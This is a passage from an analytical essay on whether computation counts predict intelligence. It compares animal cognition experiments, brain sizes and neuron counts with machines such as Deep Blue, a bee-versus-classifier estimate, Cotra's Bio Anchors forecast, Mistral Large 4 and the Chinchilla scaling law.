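| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95.0% |
| Coyote | 85.2 | 95.0% |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Domestic dog | 87.0 | 79.1% |
| Gray wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 76.7% |

Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. Wolves did much worse than coyotes, their close relatives, although wolves' brains are 50% larger. Among the ten bird species with data, however, absolute brain size did predict scores, and better than relative size did.

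Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron counts might explain why crows match apes on the cylinder task. Later counts explain this only partly. A chimpanzee has about 25 times a raven's brain volume but five or six times as many neurons in the cortex or its bird counterpart, which is still a large difference between two animals that both scored 100%. The task may be too easy to separate them. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a problem the animal could have solved, so the task can't rank the highest-scoring species, and it presumably couldn't be used to compare chimpanzees with adult humans either.

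The A-not-B results are weaker evidence. Each animal had only one trial, and nine species could not take the test. The middle of the three containers never held food. As Kabadayi and colleagues understand the scoring, an animal that searched there counted as failing to control itself, although it had formed no habit of looking there. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on this task, and argues from this that only they can inhibit such habits. It also states that brain size and score were linked only in monkeys and apes. This is true of the A-not-B task, but MacLean and colleagues found a link among non-primates on the cylinder task.

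The elephant matters most here because it has the largest brain of any animal in the study. Suzana Herculano-Houzel notes that the Asian elephants failed the A-not-B task badly. This fits her view that the number of cortical neurons matters more than brain size, though she allows that the elephants may not have cared about the food.

There is also some doubt about whether the tasks measure self-control. The psychologist Michael Beran objects in *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) to the inferences MacLean and colleagues draw from them. Researchers usually reserve the term for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, which is a more complex skill than holding back a useless movement.

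### General ability among primates

A single task is a poor guide to overall ability, so in 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined earlier experiments on primates. They found that some species consistently outperformed others across a wide range of tasks, took this as a sign of general ability, and estimated that ability for each group. In 2007 they compared eight measures of brain size to see which best predicted those estimates, according to *Bigger Is Smarter!*, a Grand Valley State University press release.

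Overall brain and neocortex size both predicted ability well, while the measures that corrected for body size did not. The researchers were surprised that the whole brain did just as well as the neocortex. This result should be only weak evidence against the number of cortical neurons as a measure of capacity, though. In primates, that number rises almost in step with brain mass, so it is hard to separate their effects by studying primates alone.

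Deaner did not think brain size would predict intelligence in every case. He said that elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, "yet it's hard for us to imagine that they are smarter than we are". He also noted that men have larger brains than women on average but show no consistent difference in IQ. He concluded that some correction for body size is probably necessary, but that a complete correction is almost certainly a mistake. The best predictor among primates therefore appears to fail for elephants and whales, the animals that cause the most trouble for a compute threshold. The analysis also left out humans, so it does not measure the size of the human lead.

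### Toddlers, apes and ravens on the same battery

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 human children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as copying someone's solution or using a pointing gesture to find a reward.

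On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes got about 35%.

At that age, a child's brain is already well over twice the mass of a chimpanzee's. If a larger brain improved every ability, the children should have scored higher on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special abilities for learning from other people, which help them acquire other skills.

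The comparison between the apes and the children has two problems. Many of the apes were adults with years of experience handling objects, so the children may learn faster than their tie with the apes on physical tasks suggests. The social tasks favoured the children because the experimenters were human, so the chimpanzees had to read the gestures of another species.

In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues gave a similar battery of tests to eight hand-raised ravens. By four months of age, the birds did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, apart from the spatial ones. The sample is small, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the ravens' cylinder scores as a quirk of one test.

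### Why a low score can mislead

Chappell (2016) writes in *Bird brains* that researchers in this area have long struggled with how best to measure brain size and how to compare cognitive abilities between species. They can now use neuron counts for the first problem, but comparing cognitive abilities is still difficult.

Some animals fail because the apparatus is unfamiliar. Zebra finches, song sparrows, swamp sparrows and orange amazons all improved during their ten trials on the cylinder task, perhaps because they were learning what a transparent wall is. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had seen transparent surfaces since they were young. On the A-not-B task, New Caledonian crows that had practised following human hands did significantly better than those that had not. Parrots are good at waiting for a delayed reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the question of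 whether the cylinder task measures their inhibition properly.

An animal can also fail a test because the task doesn't suit its body. Researchers were slow to discover that elephants could use a tool to reach food overhead, because they gave the elephants sticks. An elephant holds a stick with its trunk, which it also needs to smell and feel for the food. In 2011, Preston Foerder and colleagues reported that a young elephant named Kandula never used the sticks but spontaneously rolled a large cube under the food and stood on it.

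An animal may do worse than it could because it lacks motivation, for example when it is full, nervous or bored. Researchers can check for this by measuring how often the animal still makes mistakes after its learning has levelled off, since a high rate suggests that it isn't trying. Animals may also differ in how they trade speed against accuracy.

Even an apparent difference between species may come from the particular animals tested. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, chimpanzees are reputed to be less tolerant of one another than other primates, but tolerance varies more between groups of chimpanzees than it supposedly does between species. Wild and captive conditions can differ in similar ways. Patterns across species also don't always hold within one. MacLean and colleagues found that primates with more varied diets had better inhibitory control, but *Inhibitory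 control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study in which pheasants with poor control had more varied diets.

Most of these problems lower scores, so success is usually more informative than failure. The ravens' success shows that a 14-gram brain is enough for the cylinder task, but the elephants' failure on the A-not-B task is much weaker evidence of what an elephant's brain can do.

### Asking people to judge animals

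Researchers can also assess animal intelligence from behaviour in the wild instead of laboratory tests. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) gathered published observations of two primates and two parrots, removed details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate, and asked 83 people how intelligent the behaviour seemed. Participants also rated how relevant each kind of behaviour was to intelligence, and the study weighted the scores by those ratings.

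| | Primate | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion |
| Fewer neurons | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion |

On balance, participants judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, mainly because those animals used tools and the other two did not. Participants didn't consistently favour either birds or primates, which slightly supports the idea that the number of neurons matters more than their arrangement.

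There is some support for this method. Spouses' ratings of each other's intelligence correlate with test scores at 0.6, and ratings by strangers who have only watched a short video of the person reading aloud correlate at 0.38. Among primates, the number of reports of clever behaviour in the wild correlates with laboratory performance at 0.7. But people have far more experience judging other people than judging unfamiliar animals, and AI Impacts had no test scores to check these ratings against.

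Asking more people would not have helped much, because the four animals allowed only two comparisons, which is too few to show that neurons cause tool use. More raters would only make it more certain that people find tool use impressive. The ratings also depend on which behaviours biologists have happened to observe and publish.

A direct test of closely related birds gave a different result. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots were better at waiting for a delayed reward than great green macaws and blue-throated macaws, despite having about half as many neurons. Both macaw species belong to the same genus as the macaw in the AI Impacts comparison, which pooled observations from each animal's whole genus. However, waiting for a reward is only one ability.

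### How more memory could produce a new ability

None of these studies finds a point at which more brain capacity suddenly makes an animal human-like. A capacity threshold could still matter if a modest increase made new kinds of thought possible. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that this happened in human evolution.

One theory is that genetic changes gave humans more information-processing capacity by increasing the number and density of neurons in the cortex. This capacity is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. According to this theory, memory, attention and learning all improved together. "Silver bullet" theories instead explain human intelligence by one special adaptation, such as grammar or understanding other minds. One objection to them is that an adaptation for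 language would not explain mathematics or tool use. Another is that people have to learn most of these skills.

The theory makes three predictions. The first is that other animals should have some success at everything supposedly unique to humans. In one study, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied the first one or two stages of opening a puzzle box, but only children of three or four copied all three stages. Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool. A bonobo trained from infancy to use symbols could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water".

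The second prediction is that humans should do better even on simple tests that have nothing to do with language or social life. Cantlon and Piantadosi collect many results of this kind:

| Task | Other animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the odd one out of three objects, to 90% correct | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials, monkeys 3,508 | 203 trials at age 3 to 5, and 96 at age 6 |
| Telling sequences apart, to 90% correct | Macaques 400 trials | 30 trials |
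| Learning pictures | Pigeons 1,000 in 700 sessions, baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years | More than 2,500 in five hours |
| Repeating a sequence of locations | Baboons three or four items | Up to six items |
| Finding matching pairs of cards | Chimpanzees and macaques fewer than 4 cards | More than 12 cards |

These gaps are large, and an adaptation for grammar seems unlikely to help anyone pick out the odd wooden block. But adults can put many of these tasks into words, and instructions speed up children's learning further. Practice can also narrow the gap. After roughly 10,000 trials over a year on a touchscreen task, chimpanzees that saw five numerals for less than a second could usually touch their locations in order about as well as untrained people. With six numerals, the chimpanzees scored 65% and people scored 80%.

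The third prediction is that differences in amount can become differences in kind, so that one more item of memory can give an animal a new ability. Suppose an animal sees the sequence ABAB. Only the fourth item completes the repeated pair, so an animal that can hold just three items in memory can memorise fragments but cannot find the pattern, however long it looks. An animal that can hold four can discover the rule "repeat the pair" and apply it to CDCD or to a much longer sequence.

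Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that searches for short programs to describe a sequence. If the shortest program is no shorter than the sequence, there is no pattern to learn, and the model can do no better than store the sequence. They ran the model on every possible sequence and found that short sequences generally had no shorter program. Patterns began to appear once the model's memory could hold more than four or five items.

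Some researchers argue that many human abilities require handling four items at once. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" relates two pairs of items. A nested pattern such as AABB, in which one pair sits inside another, can be told apart from simple repetition only once it has four items. Some support comes from three- to five-year-olds, whose ability to handle several relations at once explains 80% of the age-related variation in how well they understand that someone else can hold a false belief.

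### Where the four-item threshold falls

This is a much better argument for a threshold than de Garis or Kurzweil offers, because it gives a reason why something should change at a particular point. But it doesn't clearly put that point between humans and other animals. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves report that baboons do better than chance with four items and that trained chimpanzees manage five. They would probably reply that an animal needs to hold the items reliably while comparing them, and that doing slightly better than chance isn't enough. If so, the requirement is more than four items' worth of memory, and nobody has measured how much more.

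The evidence from child development also does not fit neatly with a single threshold. One paper proposes that children become able to represent rules across four items between the ages of three and five, but it also cites research that puts the ability to understand relations among four things at age eleven.

Another argument that extra memory made humans different in kind from apes comes from the theory of computation. A computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognise only regular languages, the simplest class of patterns. With slightly faster growth, it can recognise others. This is proven, but it concerns inputs that get longer without limit. Any brain has a fixed, finite memory, so in the strict mathematical sense both humans and chimpanzees are limited to regular languages. The theorem shows that more memory can produce a difference in kind, but not that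 this happened between apes and humans.

The theory also lacks a single measure of capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled it in humans, yet they also cite an estimate that people have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons. They admit that capacity is difficult to measure directly. If researchers infer an animal's capacity from its test scores, they can't then use that capacity to explain the same scores. The neural side of the theory is imprecise too, since cortical density alone would rank mice above humans.

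### Special adaptations for relations, language and sequences

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that human and animal minds differ in kind. On their view, animals can learn that two things look alike, but only humans reason about relations between relations, such as seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. This ability would support causal reasoning, culture and an understanding of other minds.

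Some animals pass simple versions of these tests. Chimpanzees can match a pair of identical objects to another pair of identical objects after they have learned tokens for "same" and "different". Crows have done the same with shapes, colours and sizes without learning tokens. Penn and colleagues could object that the animals might be responding to how varied each picture looks, without comparing the relations. This objection is fair for the easiest tests, but it will need direct evidence if animals keep passing harder ones.

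Many linguists think only humans can join two elements into a unit and then join that unit with others to build sentences of any length. Over nine months, the average utterance of a child who had similar training to the bonobo grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, but he had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this trouble to limited memory, but a linguist could equally attribute it to an inability to join "the peas" and "the sweet potatoes" into one unit.

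The case for a difference of degree is stronger with nested symbol sequences. People generalised from a few examples in a nested way, and macaques learned to do the same after extra training. Crows did at least as well as the macaques. If the ability were all or nothing, extra training should not have helped the macaques.

A newer test measures sensitivity to geometric regularity. People find the odd shape out much more easily when the other shapes are regular, such as squares. In 2021, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues found no such effect in baboons and suggested that it might be unique to humans. In 2025, Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder found the effect in two carrion crows, which weakens that claim. The result also casts doubt on ranking animals by brain size, since a baboon's brain is many times larger than a crow's.

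Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind offer the closest rival to Cantlon and Piantadosi's account, since they also use memory to explain the difference between humans and other animals. They argue that humans have a special memory for the order of events, and that other animals keep only a fading trace of each thing they have seen or heard. In 2017 they reviewed 108 experiments on how 14 species tell sequences apart. Humans reached nearly 100% correct in 10 trials, while rats took thousands to do better than chance with two sequences of three items. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the same review as evidence of a difference in amount.

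The two theories make different predictions about very short sequences. If an animal's memory is merely small, it should do well with two items and fail with longer sequences, but if it doesn't record order, it should struggle even with two. Lind and colleagues tested this with bonobos in 2023. After about 2,000 trials, the bonobos still had trouble distinguishing one order of two coloured shapes from other orders, while people learned to do this quickly.

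The bonobo result supports the idea that humans have a special memory for order. The chimpanzees' success on the touchscreen isn't strong evidence against this idea, because all the numerals appeared at once and the chimpanzees already knew their order. The baboons that repeated three or four locations are a better counterexample, although they scored well below humans. If Enquist and colleagues are right, enlarging an ape's brain without changing how it stores order would not produce human thought.

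### Abilities that depend on other people

Cultural accounts place much of the difference between humans and other animals outside the individual brain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich argues that people are capable mainly because they inherit skills built up over many generations, often without understanding why the skills work. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in central Australia in 1861 in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers' brains were presumably no different from those of the Aboriginal people, but they ate nardoo, a fern, without preparing it in the way that makes it safe.

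The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes cross-cultural work, including studies of the Pirahã people of the Amazon, that found that exact number concepts depend on having words for numbers. Exact counting is unique to humans, but it isn't universal among them, as researchers long assumed it was. A measure of individual brain capacity can't explain why one group of people has this ability and another does not.

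Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised among people and taught for years don't learn to talk the way children do. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that social learning is especially demanding, since the learner has to keep up with someone else. On this view, greater capacity made culture possible, and culture then added to it. For example, words pack complicated ideas into single units, and writing stores information outside the head.

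The two accounts are fairly compatible, but together they weaken the case for a threshold in any individual brain. If a small increase in capacity allowed people to accumulate knowledge, most of what now separates humans from chimpanzees came later, through learning from other people.

### Capacity in behaviour and operations per second

Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the human advantage as a higher "bit rate". Their bits measure how much information someone stores, learns or passes on, whereas the bits per second in de Garis's formula count signals crossing synapses.

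The brain's rate of computation can be far higher than the rate at which behaviour conveys information. In 2025, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries about one bit because English text is predictable. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs 10¹⁴ for every bit of behaviour. A brain that used its operations slightly more efficiently could convey more information with the same number of operations.

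The ABAB argument depends even less on speed. Recognising the pattern requires holding four items in memory, so making a three-item memory a thousand times faster would not help. A four-item memory would still be enough at half the speed, as long as the first items had not faded before the last one arrived. Evidence that memory capacity matters therefore does not support a threshold in operations per second.

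The argument leaves room for minds above the human level. People have trouble with sentences that contain more than two levels of nesting, and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that some patterns are too long or complex for humans to grasp. A mind with much more working memory might find these patterns obvious. That would be a difference in kind, but it would depend on how many items the mind can hold and relate at once, and the theory gives no way to convert that number into a multiple of 10¹⁶.

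A defender of compute thresholds could still argue that operations and memory rise together, since both depend on having more neurons and connections. Elephants would be a good test because their cortex may have more synapses than a human's but has only about a third as many neurons. If synaptic operations determine how long a sequence an animal can remember, elephants should do at least as well as people. If the number of cortical neurons matters more, they should do about as well as chimpanzees. The memory task would have to suit an animal that explores with its trunk.

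## Machines whose operations can be counted

Engineers know fairly precisely how many operations a computer performs, but nobody knows this for an animal brain. Machines therefore allow a more direct test of whether operation counts track ability, at least on tasks that both machines and animals can do.

### Deep Blue

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimates that its special-purpose chips worked out chess moves as fast as an ordinary computer running at 3×10¹² instructions per second, about 1/30 of his figure of 10¹⁴ for the human brain. At the rate per gram he uses for the retina, that speed corresponds to about 60 grams of brain tissue, slightly less than a capuchin monkey has.

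Moravec thinks the match supports his estimate of the brain's computing power, because Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If Deep Blue had won with 1/3,000 of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would have sounded about as plausible. The match does show that a machine can beat the best human at one difficult task with less computation than the brain performs by most estimates.

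Arithmetic is a more extreme case. Moravec estimates that people following instructions one at a time, as a general-purpose computer does, carry out less than one per second. The human brain therefore rates at 10¹⁴ instructions per second when compared with vision programs, but below 1 when compared with a pocket calculator.

### Honeybees and an image classifier

Honeybees allow a closer comparison, because biologists have tested them on a task much like one AI researchers use. An Open Philanthropy intern, guicost, did the calculations in a forum post.

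The bee results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze with three chambers and saw a sample picture on the wall at the end of the first. It flew through a hole in that wall into the second chamber, where it could see four pictures through a transparent screen, at the back of the third. Each picture had a tube beside it, and only the tube by the matching picture led to sugar water. The first tube the bee landed on counted as its choice.

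During three days of training, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits and learned to choose the picture identical to the sample. The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. The researchers then put up four new pictures, so the bees could match the sample only by category. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

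The bees had done no better with identical pictures. guicost suspects that the pictures looked too small, at about 20 by 20 pixels. The researchers kept moving the rewarded picture so that the bees couldn't memorise its position, and a control test ruled out smell. But the bees also got sugar for correct choices during the category test, in which each made about 28 visits, so they may have learned something about the new pictures.

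For the machine, guicost chose a neural network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. After seeing one example from each of five categories, it assigns a new 32-by-32-pixel picture to the right category 72.8% of the time. By a rough conversion, the bees' 60% accuracy with four options is equivalent to about 55% with five. Other networks scored up to about 90%, but guicost picked the least accurate one because its accuracy was closest to the bees'.

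The network needs about 2×10⁷ FLOP per picture. For the bee, the post takes the middle of Carlsmith's ranges for human neurons and applies them to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses:

- signals: 10⁹ synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP per spike ≈ 3×10⁹ FLOP/s
- deciding when to fire: 10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

About a third of the bee's brain handles most of the learning and visual processing, so roughly 4×10⁹ FLOP/s is available for the task. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses 2×10¹⁰ FLOP. The classifier used about 1,000 times less computation than the bee and was somewhat more accurate.

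The factor of 1,000 is very uncertain. The five-second figure is a guess, and using the ends of Carlsmith's ranges would put the factor anywhere from about 17 to 90,000. The comparison also leaves out training, in which the bees needed orders of magnitude fewer practice tasks than the network.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, objected that a program built for one task should be more efficient than an animal that evolved to do many. Bees also use their eyes to judge depth and detect movement, and they can probably classify more kinds of images than the network can. A bee might also recognise the right picture but fly to another one because it wants to do something else. Shah guessed that these points change the result by a factor of about 50. He concluded that AI that could transform the world might run on a twentieth of the human brain's computation, rather than a thousandth.

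I think Shah is right about the direction, though his 50 is only a guess. A bee's whole brain has to be running for it to choose a picture, and nobody knows how many of its operations the choice requires. A fair comparison would need a machine that does everything a bee does.

Bees may also save computation by moving. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* (2025) describes a computer model, built by HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues, of how a flying bee learns patterns. The model's neurons became sensitive to particular directions and movements through repeated exposure, without any reward. The model was much better at telling a plus sign from a multiplication sign when it scanned only the lower half of each, as real bees do. Even a small network could recognise human faces.

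This shows that a few neurons can be enough for such tasks, but a real bee might use many more. If the model is right about scanning, the computation a task requires depends partly on how the animal moves, and counting operations in the brain will miss this. The bees in the maze may have been at a disadvantage because they had to choose from a distance and couldn't scan the pictures closely.

### Cannell's ranking of brains and AI systems

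In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, put animals and AI systems into a single ranking. He proposed that the ability of a well-designed system is roughly proportional to all the computation it performs while learning:

operations while learning = operations per second × seconds of learning

For an AI system, this is its training compute. For most animals, Cannell multiplies the number of synapses by 100 signals per second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honeybee has 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, so it gets 10¹⁷ operations. These are some of his figures:

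| System | Operations while learning | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 10¹¹ | Finds food and avoids harm |
| DQN | 4×10¹⁵ | Plays Atari video games |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ | Forages, navigates and learns patterns |
| AlexNet | 5×10¹⁷ | Classifies photographs |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | Hunts and avoids predators |
| AlphaGo | 5×10²⁰ | Plays Go at professional level |
| Cat | 2×10²¹ | Ambushes prey, plays and explores |
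| Raven | 2×10²² | Uses tools and plans |
| VPT | 5×10²² | Makes diamond tools in the game Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3×10²³ | Writes text on many subjects |
| Human | 10²⁵ | Everything people do |
| Ethereum mining | 5×10²⁸ | Guesses numbers |

The general trend that ability rises with the number of operations is believable. Ravens can do more than roundworms, and GPT-3 can do more than AlexNet. But several systems rank differently by operations than by ability.

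The computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum between 2018 and 2022 performed 5,000 times as many operations as a human does by age 30, but they learned nothing. Cannell includes them as a contrast, and his rule covers only systems that learn efficiently. As with Lloyd's colliding nuclei, the count is meaningful only after someone decides which operations are useful.

AlphaGo ranks between the lizard and the cat in operations. It plays Go better than almost any human, but a cat can do many things that AlphaGo can't. Which is more capable overall depends on how much weight each ability gets, so this part of the table hardly has a ranking by ability to compare with the ranking by operations.

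The ranking of the animals also depends on how long they take to mature. Cannell gives the raven ten times as many operations as the cat. A factor of about two comes from its extra neurons, and the rest comes from his assumption that ravens take five times as long to mature. Time spent learning may well matter, but a threshold in operations per second does not account for it.

The ranking of brains against machines is even less certain. Cannell thinks neurons average about one spike per second, not 100, but he counts each signal as equivalent to about 100 operations in an artificial network. If a signal is equivalent to only one operation, the human total falls to 10²³, below GPT-3's, and the raven's falls to 2×10²⁰, below AlphaGo's. Both one and 100 are within Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

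Cannell considers some large animals that might not fit. He accepts the disputed count of 37 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale and concludes that it may have more synapses than a human. He attributes its lack of technology to its faster growth, its few opportunities to use tools, and the small burden a big brain places on a huge body. These explanations may be correct, but only the first concerns the number of operations.

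### Forecasts from brain computation

Cannell used his ranking to forecast that AI would match humans between 2026 and 2032. Two years earlier, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had made a much longer and more cautious forecast of the same kind for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra assumed that such a system would need roughly as much compute to run as the human brain, with a central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Her possible estimates for training it ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, for what a human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute that followed, she gave transformative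 AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The bee comparison was a check on her first step. Reducing the running compute in her model by a factor of 1,000 moved the middle date from about 2050 to 2035. Because the bee estimate was so uncertain, guicost recommended moving the date only to about 2045.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay begins with Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argues, much as Carlsmith does with the bridge, that the amount of computation the brain uses doesn't determine how much a different design needs. He adds that a machine's needs depend on how well its builders understand intelligence. He also thinks Cotra's dates are too late, but he would not have trusted her method even if its dates had matched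 his.

Her defenders reply that the method estimates the latest date, not the exact one. If training on a huge scale would work by 2050, a better method could only bring the date forward. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the brain-sized system would work. A limit that may be decades too late is also of little help to anyone who wants to know how much computation human-level ability takes.

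In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judges that the forecast's premises were impressively correct but that its conclusion was twenty years too late. Cotra had expected computation to keep growing and AI to improve with it, and both happened. By 2022 she had already moved her middle date to 2040. Yudkowsky's view that the dates were too late has held up well so far, though he gave few numbers of his own. He once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

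Later commentators often blame Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed the requirement would halve every two to three years. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 16 if it halved every two and a half years, and by a factor of about 33,000 if it halved every eight months.

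Anyone who sets a compute threshold faces the same problem. Cotra at least included a rate of progress in her model, whereas setting a fixed threshold means assuming there will be no progress.

### A current language model

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example because its size is public. Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026 and, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, published the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 29 October.

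The model has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, a word or part of a word. Each token is processed by four of the model's 128 sub-networks, called experts, plus one that is always on. Mistral (2026) puts the number of active parameters at 52 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives 49 to 52 billion. The difference may depend on whether the count includes the layers that convert text into numbers and back. For a smaller model, Mistral lists 6 billion active parameters without those layers and 8 billion with them.

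Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, the model therefore uses:

- 2 FLOP × 5×10¹⁰ parameters = 10¹¹ FLOP per token
- 10¹¹ FLOP × 100 tokens per second = 10¹³ FLOP/s

This leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes substantial in long texts.

The result is a thousandth of the usual human threshold of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. If a human brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and computation is proportional to brain mass, a raven's brain performs about 10¹⁴ and a mouse's about 3×10¹², which would place the model between the two.

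The model would rank much higher if we counted the operations its hardware can perform. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that it needs four data-centre chips even when compressed. Each such chip can perform very roughly 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second, so the installation passes the human threshold, while a single conversation falls far below it. The rest of the capacity mostly lets the machine serve many users at once. Running one conversation ten times faster would raise its rate to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s without improving the answers.

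The model reads text and images and can take in up to a million tokens at a time. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* found that the preview wrote good French but was weaker at coding and analysis. On a benchmark of legal work, it completed only 15.8% of the tasks, though that was more than any of the five other models compared. Tom's Hardware reports that it scored 82% on one cybersecurity test and 16% on another.

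A raven can't do any of this, and Mistral Large 4 can't reach around a transparent tube because it has no body. We can therefore learn little about either of them from the model's position below the raven.

Comparing language models with one another avoids some of these difficulties. The table gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The scores come from Tom's Hardware. The last column is twice the number of active parameters.

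| Model | Index score | Active parameters | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 42 billion | 8×10¹⁰ |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 40 billion | 8×10¹⁰ |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 104 billion | 2×10¹¹ |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 18 billion | 4×10¹⁰ |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 16 billion | 3×10¹⁰ |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 38 | 49–52 billion | 10¹¹ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 49 billion | 10¹¹ |

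The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.1. GLM-5.3-Flash beats Mistral Large 4 with little more than a third of the operations per token. Operations per token (or per second, at equal speeds) are therefore a poor guide to which of these models is better. The table doesn't show that running compute is unimportant, because seven models are a small sample and the models that write more tokens before answering also use more computation per task.

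Further training can also improve a model without changing how much compute it uses per token when it runs. The preview scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. After three more weeks of training by trial and error, the released version scored 41%, according to Lautier.

Mistral claims an even larger improvement between generations. According to Gerke's *Large 4*, the model scored 59.9% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step tasks, while its predecessor scored 6.3%. If the predecessor was Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters according to Mistral (2025), the score rose more than ninefold with about a quarter more computation per token. Independent testers had not confirmed these scores when the preview came out.

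### Why a fixed number changes meaning

Training compute might be a better basis for a threshold, since it covers all the computation that went into a model, but it has the same problem when methods change. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the stronger model on most tests. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, in which a model is trained by attempting problems, and at that time this improved a model with less computation than making it bigger. A threshold between the two training totals would have put GPT-4.5 in the higher class, even though it was the weaker model.

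A defender of compute thresholds can fairly reply that more computation reliably improves performance when the methods stay the same. Chess programs went from beginner level in 1956 to champion level in 1997 with the help of a few good ideas and, as Moravec notes, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. For language models, there is even a formula. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this equation to the results:

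loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*⁰·³⁴ + 411 ÷ *D*⁰·²⁸

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6×10²³ FLOP, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Making *N* and *D* each ten times larger would take 100 times the computation and reduce the loss to 1.81. No amount of computation would bring the loss below 1.69, so this increase would halve the part that can be removed.

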